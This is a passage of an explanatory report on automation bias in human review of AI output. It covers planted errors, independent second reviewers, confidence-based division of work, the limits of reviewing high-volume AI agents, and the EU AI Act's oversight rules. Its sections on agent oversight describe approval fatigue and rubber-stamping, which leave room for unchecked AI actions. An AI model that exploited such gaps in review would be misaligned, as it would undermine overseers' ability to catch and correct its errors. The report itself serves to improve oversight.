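In a second task, participants saw random biographical details instead of scores. Of those who chose a culprit, 51% picked the man who had supposedly committed similar crimes, and 23% picked the man who had supposedly served in the military. Background details may therefore be more important to hide than scores, but the two tasks are hard to compare because the faces in this one were Black, those in the other were White, and most participants were White. All the candidates in both tasks were presumably innocent,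 so the experiment can't show whether hiding information would make people miss guilty ones.

Stewart and Kukucka recommend removing background details, hiding scores and shuffling lists, or at least withholding the scores until the examiner has recorded a decision. They did not test any of these procedures. The main drawback of shuffling is that it removes the ranking, which is useful when the system is good. Without it, an examiner cannot start with the most likely candidates and has to look through a list of a hundred faces to the end.

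### Hiding the source

Hiding whether a person or an AI produced something stops reviewers from deferring to it just because it came from a machine. A preregistered grading experiment by Goulas and colleagues gives some idea of how much hiding the source could help. The AI label made teachers' errors 22% larger on undermarked work and had no detectable effect on overmarked work.

Every mark in the experiment had a label showing its source, so the effect of hiding the source is still untested. If teachers treated an unlabelled mark as they treated a colleague's, hiding the AI label would remove less than a fifth of the error on undermarked work.

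The reason for the difference is also uncertain. Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of it to how able and responsible teachers thought the AI was. But on average, teachers rated the AI less favorably than the colleague, and they gave these ratings after entering their own marks. Deference was strongest among younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology, and a school might well choose such teachers to review its AI's marks.

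In most workplaces, reviewers know they are checking an AI. A school that wanted to hide the source would have to mix teachers' marks and the AI's marks in one queue. Hiding the source would also keep reviewers from looking for the mistakes that a particular system tends to make.

### The effort of correcting an answer

Approving an AI's answer often takes one click, while rejecting it means finding the right answer and typing it in. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether this extra work matters. They asked 2,784 people recruited online to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The figures supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had planted the errors. Half the participants only had to mark wrong figures as incorrect, and the other half also had to enter the right figure.

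People who had to enter the right figure corrected fewer of the AI's errors but made fewer needless corrections. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though the difference was no longer significant once Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems mainly to have made people less willing to reject a figure. It may also have prevented some needless corrections, because a person who looks up the correct number may discover that the AI already had it.

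Making corrections easier would probably help reviewers catch more errors, but it would also lead to more needless changes. Accuracy in the experiment was measured on seven tables, four of which had wrong figures. With an AI that is usually right, the needless changes could outnumber the extra errors caught, as they did for the warned reviewer in the earlier hypothetical example.

Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people judge the AI's answers and a different group correct the ones the first group flags. The experiment didn't test this arrangement. Besides saving effort, it would give the second group a chance to notice when the first had flagged a right answer. Errors that the first group missed would still get through.

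Another possibility is to make approval as much work as rejection, for example by asking reviewers to point to the table cell that supports the AI's figure. Reviewers would then have no incentive to approve just to save effort, and they would have to look at the evidence either way. But this would slow down every case, including the easy ones.

Two other results suggest limits to what such changes can do. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants had no meaningful effect, much like the bonus in the study by Recchia and colleagues. The type of error also mattered far more than the effort needed to correct it. Participants caught 82% of figures with a typing error and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for a valid figure, which were at the bottom of every screen.

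Participants who were skeptical of AI did better than those who liked it, mainly because they let fewer errors through. But they also made more needless corrections, and more than half the figures were wrong, which favors reviewers who reject a lot. Choosing skeptics as reviewers might have no advantage with a more reliable AI.

### Why people miss rare errors

People who look for something rare tend to miss it when it appears. Psychologists call this the low prevalence effect and have found it in airport baggage screeners looking for weapons and doctors looking for cancer. People who review a good AI system's output face the same difficulty, because nearly everything they check is right.

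*The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison* (Growns, Dunn and colleagues, 2022) tested 224 people, about half of them forensic science trainees and the rest untrained. Each person looked at 100 pairs of fingerprints and judged whether the two prints in each pair came from the same finger. Some participants saw 50 pairs that did not match, while the others saw only ten.

| | 50 of 100 pairs don't match | 10 of 100 pairs don't match |
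|---|---|---|
| Non-matching pairs wrongly called matches | 45% | 70% |
| Matching pairs wrongly called non-matches | 29% | 13% |

The trainees were better at the task overall, though the rarity of non-matches affected them just as much. When non-matches were rare, participants became more willing to call any pair a match, but their ability to tell matches from non-matches did not change significantly. Feedback after every answer did not prevent this shift, and participants probably learned from the feedback how rare non-matches were.

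This shift is partly sensible. If the people in the right-hand column had kept the error rates in the left-hand one, they would have made about 31 errors per hundred pairs instead of 19, because the extra matches they wrongly rejected would have far outnumbered the extra non-matches they caught. The shift makes things worse only if wrongly declaring a match does nearly six times as much harm as wrongly rejecting one. In a criminal case, it may well do that much harm. A hospital reviewing AI readings for tumors could reach a similar conclusion, but a company checking product descriptions probably would not.

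Growns and colleagues report that earlier attempts to reduce this effect with explicit warnings largely failed, as did making people respond more slowly and letting them correct their answers. Their own attempt, which had participants compare the prints one area at a time, did not help either. Professionals in other fields have been as susceptible as novices, though this experiment did not include practicing fingerprint examiners.

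### Planted errors

If reviewers miss errors because they seldom see any, an organization can show them more. Forensic laboratories can do this with blind proficiency tests, in which managers slip samples with known answers into ordinary casework. Growns and colleagues suggest adding non-matching prints this way, based on research in other fields, where short bursts of frequent targets were one of the few things that reduced the low prevalence effect. Nobody has yet shown that this works for fingerprints.

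There is even less evidence from AI review. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, half the participants began with three wrong figures and the rest with three right ones. This made no meaningful difference to how well they checked the next seven. However, Beck and colleagues don't mention giving feedback on the first three figures, so many participants may not have noticed the errors. In the spacecraft study by Bahner and colleagues, results were better when an experimenter told students how well they had detected the faults. A reviewer who misses a planted error should therefore probably be told soon afterwards.

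The number of errors to plant depends on what share of cases the organization wants to be wrong. If an AI is wrong in 2 of 100 cases, planting about 9 more errors makes roughly a tenth of all cases wrong. Making half of them wrong would take 96 planted errors, which would nearly double the number of cases to review. Planting errors in short bursts would take less work than planting them constantly. The organization also has to remove any planted errors that reviewers approve before anyone acts on them. Reviewers may also become more suspicious and reject more correct outputs.

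Planted errors are more certain to be useful as a measurement. Usually nobody knows how many errors a reviewer has missed, but the organization knows exactly which ones it planted. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a conceptual article on AI in software security, recommends tracking the share of planted faults that reviewers catch over time, and comparing how often reviewers override the machine with how often it is wrong. The comparison helps identify reviewers who never override a machine that is known to make mistakes, and so are not really reviewing it.

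The measurement can mislead if the planted errors are easier to spot than the AI's own. Ghanem proposes a ratio to check for this, which amounts to

$$\rho = \frac{\text{share of the AI's own errors that the reviewer misses}}{\text{share of planted errors that the reviewer misses}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that reviewers miss the AI's own errors at the same rate as planted ones. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and a reviewer misses 20% of the planted errors. The organization would expect the reviewer to miss two of the AI's errors. If the reviewer actually misses five, the ratio is 5/2, or 2.5. To find this out, someone has to recheck a sample of approved output thoroughly. The errors they find would also make good models for the next set of planted errors.

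### Second reviewers

As with blind verification in forensic laboratories, a second reviewer helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. Ghanem explains this with a formula from research on software failures. If a case has a probability $b$ of containing an error and a reviewer has a probability $t$ of missing it, the share of cases in which an error gets through is

$$E[b\,t] = E[b]\,E[t] + \operatorname{Cov}(b,t).$$

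The covariance is positive when the AI tends to make errors in the same cases where people tend to miss them. The same reasoning applies to two reviewers. Suppose 80% of an AI's errors are easy to spot, and each reviewer misses one in ten of these. The other 20% are hard, and each reviewer misses nine in ten. Each reviewer then misses 26% of the errors overall. Both miss the same error 17% of the time, because they both tend to miss the hard ones. If their misses were unrelated, this would happen about 7% of the time.

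The second reviewer in this example still catches about a third of the errors that the first one missed, assuming the second reviewer doesn't know the first one's verdict. A second reviewer who sees the verdict and goes along with it catches none of them. The organization then pays for a second review that adds nothing, and the second signature may falsely reassure it. The FBI's verification of the Mayfield fingerprint had this weakness.

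Ideally, the second reviewer would judge the case before seeing either the AI's answer or the first reviewer's. Hiding only the first reviewer's answer isn't enough, because the AI's answer may influence both reviewers in the same way. Beck and colleagues point out that agreement between people who check the same AI suggestions can therefore overstate how good the results are.

A separate second opinion can improve discrimination, which the other procedures have mostly failed to do. The hypothetical reviewer from earlier approved 10 of 20 wrong outputs and rejected 4 of 80 right ones, a $d'$ of 1.64. If two such reviewers make unrelated mistakes and either can reject an output, about 5 wrong outputs get through and about 8 right ones get rejected. That is 13 errors instead of 14, and a $d'$ of about 1.97. If both must reject an output, 15 wrong ones get through. A third person could settle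 disagreements, adding time only in those cases. These figures are optimistic, since two reviewers' mistakes usually overlap.

Growns and colleagues cite research in which independent double reading reduced the number of rare cancers that people missed in mammograms. For AI output, hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer is still only a recommendation, which Stewart and Kukucka make for facial recognition without testing it. Ghanem hypothesizes that reviewers will share more of a machine's blind spots if they see its verdict before recording their own.

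The second reviewer could also be another AI, which would be much cheaper. But Goel and colleagues, cited by Ghanem, found that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. In another study that Ghanem describes, a majority vote among five models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been unrelated. A second model from a different company may still make the same mistakes, because companies often train their models on much of the same public data.

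### Explanations and richer displays

Many designers try to help reviewers by showing them more about how the AI reached its answer. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 240 people who judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Everyone saw photographs of each car, its specifications and an AI's overall verdict, which was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. Some got written explanations instead, and some got both.

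| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| $d'$ | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| $c$ | 0.31 | 0.56 |

The last two rows follow from the first two if an override counts as a rejection. People with the fullest display made more correct decisions mostly because they followed the AI more often, and it was usually right. They were hardly better at telling good advice from bad. Copying the AI every time would have raised their accuracy further, to 75%. If the AI had been right only half the time, the full display would have made almost no difference to their accuracy.

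Showing people the separate verdicts affected their decisions mainly when the verdicts agreed. On those cars, it raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing. Agreement did not indicate that the AI was right, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that its overall verdict was equally accurate whether the separate verdicts agreed or conflicted. The verdicts also all came from the same model, so they were hardly separate opinions.

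Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and telling people what a conflict implies about the AI's reliability. This seems sensible if conflicts predict errors in that system, but it is untested. Participants also got no feedback, so they had no chance to learn that agreement was uninformative.

The written explanations alone look slightly better. They increased how often people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, and the drop in how often they overrode wrong advice, from 40.0% to 37.7%, was not significant. But the two effects did not differ significantly, so this is weak evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

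Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies with nearly 20,000 participants and concluded that explanations may make an AI system more acceptable but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. In one of the studies, radiologists saw heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI. The heatmaps made them more accurate when the AI was right but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists focused on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. In others, complicated explanations overloaded people, and very simple ones made them more likely to accept wrong advice.

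Romeo and Conti think getting people to check the AI's output is more promising than explaining the AI to them. They cite a study of hiring decisions in which people who reviewed the AI's recommendations more thoroughly decided more accurately. Telling people about possible AI errors made them check more, while stressing their responsibility did not. This somewhat supports awareness training, though the people who checked more may have decided better for other reasons, such as being more careful in general. The designs Romeo and Conti propose for encouraging checks still need testing.

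An explanation is probably most useful when it helps the reviewer check the answer. In the emissions task, an AI could highlight the cell it took each figure from, so a reviewer would see at once if it had used the wrong year. A paragraph on why the figure was plausible would give the reviewer nothing to check. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) is a registered trial of whether contextual and explanatory cues help teachers tell good AI grading advice from bad. Its planned outcomes include how often teachers follow accurate and inaccurate advice, their workload, and how much their grades differ from one another.

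## What if the AI is more accurate than its reviewer?

Forensic laboratories hide a suspect's confession from fingerprint examiners. The strongest objection to copying this model for AI review is that an AI's answer, unlike a confession, may be the best evidence a reviewer has. If the AI is right more often than the reviewer, a procedure that weakens its influence can make the final decisions worse.

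### How good the reviewer has to be

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right 95% of the time. Its reviewer would be right 80% of the time alone, and the two make unrelated errors. In 100 cases, their answers would combine like this:

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 76 | 19 |
| AI wrong | 4 | 1 |

The AI and the reviewer disagree in 23 of the 100 cases, and the AI is right in 19 of those. Always deferring to the AI gives 95 correct answers. Resolving every disagreement correctly gives 99, because both got the remaining case wrong. Review therefore helps only if the reviewer resolves more than 19 of the 23 disagreements (about 83%) correctly.

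That is hard because reviewers initially got most of these cases wrong. Reviewers who always kept their own answer would be right in 4 of the 23. If they instead resolved 80% of the disagreements correctly, matching their accuracy on cases in general, they would finish with about 94 correct answers, still slightly fewer than the AI alone.

The standard for reviewers also rises with the AI's accuracy. A reviewer would need to resolve 59% of disagreements correctly to match an AI that is right 85% of the time, and 96% to match one that is right 99% of the time. Upgrading the AI could therefore make a helpful review step harmful, even if the reviewers were as good as before.

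Shared errors reduce the possible gain, as they do with two human reviewers. The next table keeps the AI's accuracy at 95% and the reviewer's at 80% but varies how many of the AI's five errors the reviewer would also make.

| AI errors the reviewer shares | Disagreements | AI right in | Best possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unrelated errors) | 23 | 19 | 99 |
| 3 | 19 | 17 | 97 |
| 5 | 15 | 15 | 95 |

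In the last row, the reviewer can only match the AI or do worse. But people who are less accurate than an AI can still improve on it if they make different mistakes. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* analyzed more than 2,000 written medical cases and found that mixed groups of physicians and language models diagnosed them more accurately than individual physicians, single models, and groups of only physicians or only models.

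### What happens when people and AI work together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two, and 0.46 better than people alone when people were.

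In one of the studies, for example, two tasks used the same kind of interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to copy the AI. When classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

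The comparison with the better of the two is a little harsh, because researchers identify the better one after seeing the results, while an organization has to choose beforehand. The results also vary a lot around the average. As Recchia and colleagues point out, the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction.

A newer synthesis that covers generative AI finds much the same thing. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for studies and extracted the results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. People with AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, but those studies may have differed in other ways too. The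 researchers checked the agents' work only on a small scale.

Access to a more accurate AI may hardly improve people's judgments. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without one. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

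Conversation with the AI has produced better results. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analyzed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in math, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with a language model. Alone, people were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o was right 71%. People working with GPT-4o did better than either. Even a model that scored only 39% alone raised people's accuracy by about 16 points.

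Riedl and Weidmann also analyzed an older dataset, in which people received an AI's advice and explanations but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, these people did worse than people without AI. They achieved only 21–38% of the gain possible if they had always chosen the right answer when either they or the AI had it. A caseworker who receives a risk score with a short explanation is in much the same position. Letting reviewers question the AI might help, but in Recchia and colleagues' first study, the people who questioned a model still did worse than the model.

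Reviewers may also need to learn how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed the studies in the 2024 synthesis and found that most gave participants little chance to learn. Explanations were associated with better results than the human or the AI achieved alone when participants also got feedback on outcomes, and with worse results when they didn't. Experiments are needed to confirm this because it is a comparison between studies, but it fits the earlier evidence that feedback makes training more effective.

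### How wide the gap can be

In some tests, AI is now far more accurate than the people who might review it. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that asks for information about a simulated patient, orders tests and makes a diagnosis. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases from a medical journal, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

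If the system's and the physician's errors on the emergency cases were unrelated, only the system would be right in about 42 of 100 cases, and only the physician in about 9. To match the system's accuracy, a physician choosing between the two answers would have to pick the correct one in 82% of the cases where only one was right. For the complex cases, the figure is about 90%.

These scores don't show that hospitals should let the system diagnose patients by itself. The cases were simulated, the physicians worked individually without specialist teams, and nobody measured what happened to real patients. Microsoft plans a hospital study comparing the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones. Keeping the assessments separate is useful even if the physicians turn out to be less accurate, because it shows where each goes wrong.

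### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

An organization can have people review only some of an AI's output. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested ways of dividing work between people and AI in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and they could search the web. GPT-4o, which could not, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true.

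Let $x$ be the AI's probability that a statement is true, and $V(x)$ the share of such statements that people judge correctly when they see $x$. If the AI decides alone, it chooses the likelier answer and is right with probability $\max(x, 1-x)$. To get the most correct answers, the AI should therefore decide whenever

$$V(x) < \max(x, 1-x).$$

In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's probability. When the AI was completely unsure ($x = 0.5$), people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. When the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better by following the AI.

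The researchers then tried several arrangements with new participants.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI worked better than having people review all of them, and it cut the average time people spent per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. The gain over the AI alone was only 1.6 points, but it shows that people who are less accurate than the AI can still improve the results when they work on the right cases.

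Agarwal and colleagues also estimated that a computer combining people's judgments with the AI's probabilities in the best possible way would have been right 75.3% of the time, hardly better than the 74.9% from dividing the cases. Asking people for their own judgment on every case, as judgment-first review does, would therefore add little if the AI can decide the cases it is confident about. However, the people in this calculation had already seen the AI's probability, and people put in less effort when they could see it. Independent judgments might add somewhat more.

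The participants' main problem was overconfidence in their own judgment. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. The researchers attribute participants' tendency to follow the AI too little almost entirely to this overconfidence, not to distrust of the AI. A course on automation bias could easily have made these people less accurate by encouraging them to reject more of the AI's confident answers.

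Hiding the AI's probability on the uncertain statements did almost no harm, and other research suggests it may even help. An interview from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy describes an experiment in which seeing an AI's assessment made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident but less accurate when it was uncertain. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* gives one reason. Radiologists did not account for how often they and the AI were looking at the same information. If both notice the same faint shadow, for example, a radiologist may count the AI's suspicion as a second piece of evidence. Judgment-first review therefore seems most useful when the AI is unsure.

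The fact-checking results come from members of the public, and the experiment counted every error equally. The method also depends on the AI's confidence matching its accuracy on the cases it will face, and an organization has to check this against known answers.

### Reasons to keep a less accurate reviewer

A reviewer who lowers the number of correct answers can still be worth having if missed errors do much more harm than needless changes, as with the warned reviewer in the earlier hypothetical example. But a hospital could get some of the same benefit more cheaply by having the AI flag scans at a lower level of suspicion. This argument for human review is stronger when the harms vary from case to case and nobody can specify them in advance.

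A high average can also hide a group of cases in which the AI does badly. Suppose the AI is right in 98% of 90 ordinary cases and 68% of 10 unusual ones, or 95% overall. If the reviewer is right 80% of the time in both groups, letting the reviewer decide the unusual cases would raise overall accuracy to about 96%. The AI's confidence may not identify these cases, because it can match the AI's accuracy on average and still be too high for one group of patients. The organization has to compare the AI's answers with the correct ones separately for each group.

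Reviewers may also have information that the AI lacks. For example, a doctor may have heard about a symptom that nobody entered in the record. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, argues that people can oversee narrow AI tools because they only have to decide whether an output makes sense in the wider context. A doctor who overrules the AI because of a fact it lacked has a better reason than one who just reads the same scan differently. Software could prompt reviewers to enter any information the AI lacked, then run the AI again with it.

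People may also want a person to make a decision for the sake of accountability, even if a machine would make it more accurately. In the fact-checking experiment, accuracy was 2.6 points lower when people made every final decision than under the best arrangement. Some organizations might gladly accept that loss in decisions about prison or welfare benefits. But a reviewer who has ten seconds per case and approves everything signs off on decisions without much control over them. A manager who can explain why the organization uses the system, correct its mistakes on appeal and switch it off may be more accountable than that reviewer.

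### Agents that produce too much to review

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files, sending messages or making payments, often with little human involvement. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents act and produce output faster than people can meaningfully review. Users who have to approve one step after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. Even experienced software developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

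If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day, a reviewer working eight hours without a break has about 14 seconds for each one. That isn't enough time to understand most actions, let alone decide independently what the agent should have done. Hiring enough reviewers to check every action properly could cost more than the agent saves. The policing paper similarly argues that general-purpose AI can deliver its promised productivity only to the extent that people relax their oversight.

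*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three ways to oversee an AI system. People can approve each decision, monitor the system and step in when something looks wrong, or set its goals and review its overall performance. Approving each decision gives the most control, but people start to rubber-stamp decisions when there are too many. Reviewing overall performance works at any volume but reveals harm to individuals late. The review recommends combining the three according to what is at stake, and having people approve each decision that is above a certain value or affects vulnerable people.

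In the example, the agent might have to stop for review before the 20 actions a day that nobody could undo, such as large payments or permanent deletions. At ten minutes each, these would take a reviewer 3 hours and 20 minutes. Checking a random 40 of the remaining actions for five minutes each would take just as long. This sampling won't prevent a rare disaster, but it can reveal a common fault fairly quickly. If 5% of the remaining actions were faulty, the sample would have about an 87% chance of including at least one faulty action. If only 1% were faulty, the chance would be about 33% on any one day and 87% over a working week.

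A reviewer can still make some independent judgments before the agent starts. They could list what the result must do, as with other long output, and also which files the agent should need to change. Software could then stop the agent if it tries to change any other file, although the reviewer could not foresee every file it might reasonably need to change.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important points, rotating reviewers, and training them to recognize fatigue. They also want organizations to preserve reviewers' skills, because people who rarely do a job themselves become worse at noticing when a machine does it badly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this problem an irony of automation in 1983. The recommendations draw on earlier research about automation, but the paper does not test them on people supervising agents.

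### Choosing how much to review

Having reviewers judge every case independently makes sense when this doesn't take too long and they are either at least about as accurate as the AI or have different information. When the AI is much more accurate, independent judgments are still worth collecting on a small random sample, because disagreements can help reveal new weaknesses. The organization should check those disagreements against the truth before overruling the AI.

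Targeted checking is better when the AI is more accurate overall but people do better on cases the organization can identify. These could be cases where the AI's confidence is low, types of cases it handles badly, or cases that depend on information it wasn't given. Actions that are hard or impossible to reverse also deserve a check, even if the AI is usually right about them. If they have time, reviewers should judge the low-confidence cases before they see the AI's answer.

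Case-by-case review is hard to justify when reviewers' changes do more harm than good and the remaining errors are minor or easy to reverse. The organization would still need regular audits, a way for people to appeal, and someone with the authority to stop the system.

To choose between these options, an organization needs to know how often its reviewers resolve disagreements correctly. In the 95-and-80 example, estimating a rate near 83% to within about five percentage points would take roughly 220 disagreements with known answers, which would require about 950 cases in all. The organization would also have to repeat the test after major updates.

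## Do laws and official guidance ask for awareness or for procedure?

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias. It sets a specific review procedure for only one situation, and it does not explicitly require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. Official guidance recommends more procedure and measurement, but organizations don't have to follow it.

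### Awareness and procedure in the AI Act

The Act's rules on human oversight cover "high-risk" systems. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for sensitive areas such as education, asylum and criminal justice. The Act calls the company that develops a system, such as an AI grader, the "provider" and the organization that uses it, such as a school, the "deployer".

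The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the main rule, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The table applies the rough test from earlier, sorting the relevant duties by whether each measure would still work on a reviewer who had forgotten everything about bias.

| Provision | What it requires | Type |
|---|---|---|
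| Article 4 | Providers and deployers support their staff's AI literacy | Mostly awareness |
| Article 14(4)(b) | Reviewers can "remain aware" of automation bias | Awareness |
| Article 14(4)(a) and (c) | Reviewers can understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Knowledge of the system |
| Article 14(4)(d) and (e) | Reviewers can override the output or stop the system | Neither |
| Article 14(5) | Two people separately confirm certain biometric identifications | Procedure |

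Reviewers need the power to override the system in order to reject its output, but that power is neither awareness nor procedure. It does not change what they see or when they see it, and a reviewer who finds the output convincing will not use it. The duty to explain the system's limits may help more than the duty to make reviewers aware of bias, since practice with a system's particular failures has worked better than general warnings.

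Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. How much this helps depends on what "separately" means. If each person wrongly confirms one false match in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, one false match in a hundred gets through. If the second person instead sees and follows the first one's verdict, ten in a hundred do. Article 14(5) does not explicitly forbid that, nor does it require either person to compare the faces before seeing the system's answer.

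The double check also has an exemption for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields can send an innocent person to jail, as happened to Brandon Mayfield because of the fingerprint error.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026. It did not change the wording of Article 14, but it postponed the high-risk duties. These duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in the sensitive areas, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

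Systems already on the market by then are exempt from these duties unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission can also limit the oversight rules for some products if other EU law protects people equally well.

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 has applied since February 2025 and covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. The amendments weakened it. Organizations used to have to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. Now they must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy," but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Union explained that the stricter duty did not suit every organization and burdened smaller companies in particular.

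The Act's definition of AI literacy, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, covers the skills and knowledge needed to use AI in an informed way and awareness of its risks. A course could meet that definition without mentioning automation bias. Of the duties in the table, only the AI literacy duty applies for now, and it requires the least of reviewers. Trials of short AI courses give little reason to expect it to have much effect.

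### What a duty of awareness can require

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examined who owes the duty of awareness and how anyone could enforce it. To their knowledge, Article 14 of the Act is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. The drafting history hardly explains why lawmakers named only automation bias, even though reviewers can also favor their own first opinion or distrust a good algorithm.

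Article 14 places the duty on the provider, but the deployer controls many causes of automation bias. A company that sells grading software can put a warning in the manual, but the school decides how many exercises a teacher checks per hour. Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers plausibly share the duty. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It is reasonable to infer from Article 14 that this should include awareness of automation bias, but the text does not state it.

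They also expect many providers to read the duty as requiring only notice, such as a paragraph in the instructions. They reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. A provider that never checks whether its warning made reviewers aware of anything cannot know whether it has complied.

The duty may also lead providers to overcorrect. A provider worried about a fine could design its system to make reviewers doubt the output and reject more of it. The needless rejections would harm the deployer and the people affected. The same shift in threshold made the warned reviewer in the earlier hypothetical example less accurate. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred such errors to those that come from handing decisions over to machines. If so, lawmakers accepted some loss of accuracy to protect human autonomy.

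A breach of an awareness requirement would be hard to prove, because awareness is a state of mind and an investigator cannot tell from a single bad decision whether automation bias caused it. Suppose reviewers get 20% of certain cases wrong without AI and 40% wrong when the AI gives them a wrong answer. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, an investigator would need about 80 cases reviewed without AI and about 80 in which the AI was wrong. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, reviewers would have to check about 1,600 outputs to encounter 80 wrong ones.

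Sometimes it is also unclear which decisions were wrong. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from Langer and colleagues, an AI helps select people for job interviews. Its provider considers the results fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the AI picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection fails the provider's test, but a reviewer might reasonably decide it was fair. An investigator could not easily tell whether the reviewer had made that judgment or just deferred to the AI. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that courts will have to rely on experts, who could look at what reviewers learned about automation bias or check time stamps for decisions made too quickly.

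### Is awareness only a minimum?

A defender of the Act could reply that awareness was never meant to be enough. The Act also requires oversight to be effective and match the system's risks, and reviewers to have the competence and authority to intervene. Other articles require technical documentation and record-keeping. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that if awareness alone turns out not to work, the effectiveness requirement obliges providers and deployers to take other measures that are supported by research and proportionate to the risk.

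This reading of the law seems right, and it means a company could not defend a useless review process by pointing to a training course. But the additional duties are general. Apart from the double check on biometric matches, Article 14 does not require a company to hide a score, collect a first judgment or plant errors. A company looking for something definite to do will find the duty of awareness, which is also easy to document.

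Data protection law may put more pressure on companies to change how their reviewers work. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's highest court considered whether a loan decision depended decisively on an automated score, even though a person could decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier infer that a decision can still count as automated even when the reviewer is fully aware of automation bias. A bank could therefore still be subject to this restriction if its staff attended a good course but almost always followed the score.

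### Do oversight policies assume too much?

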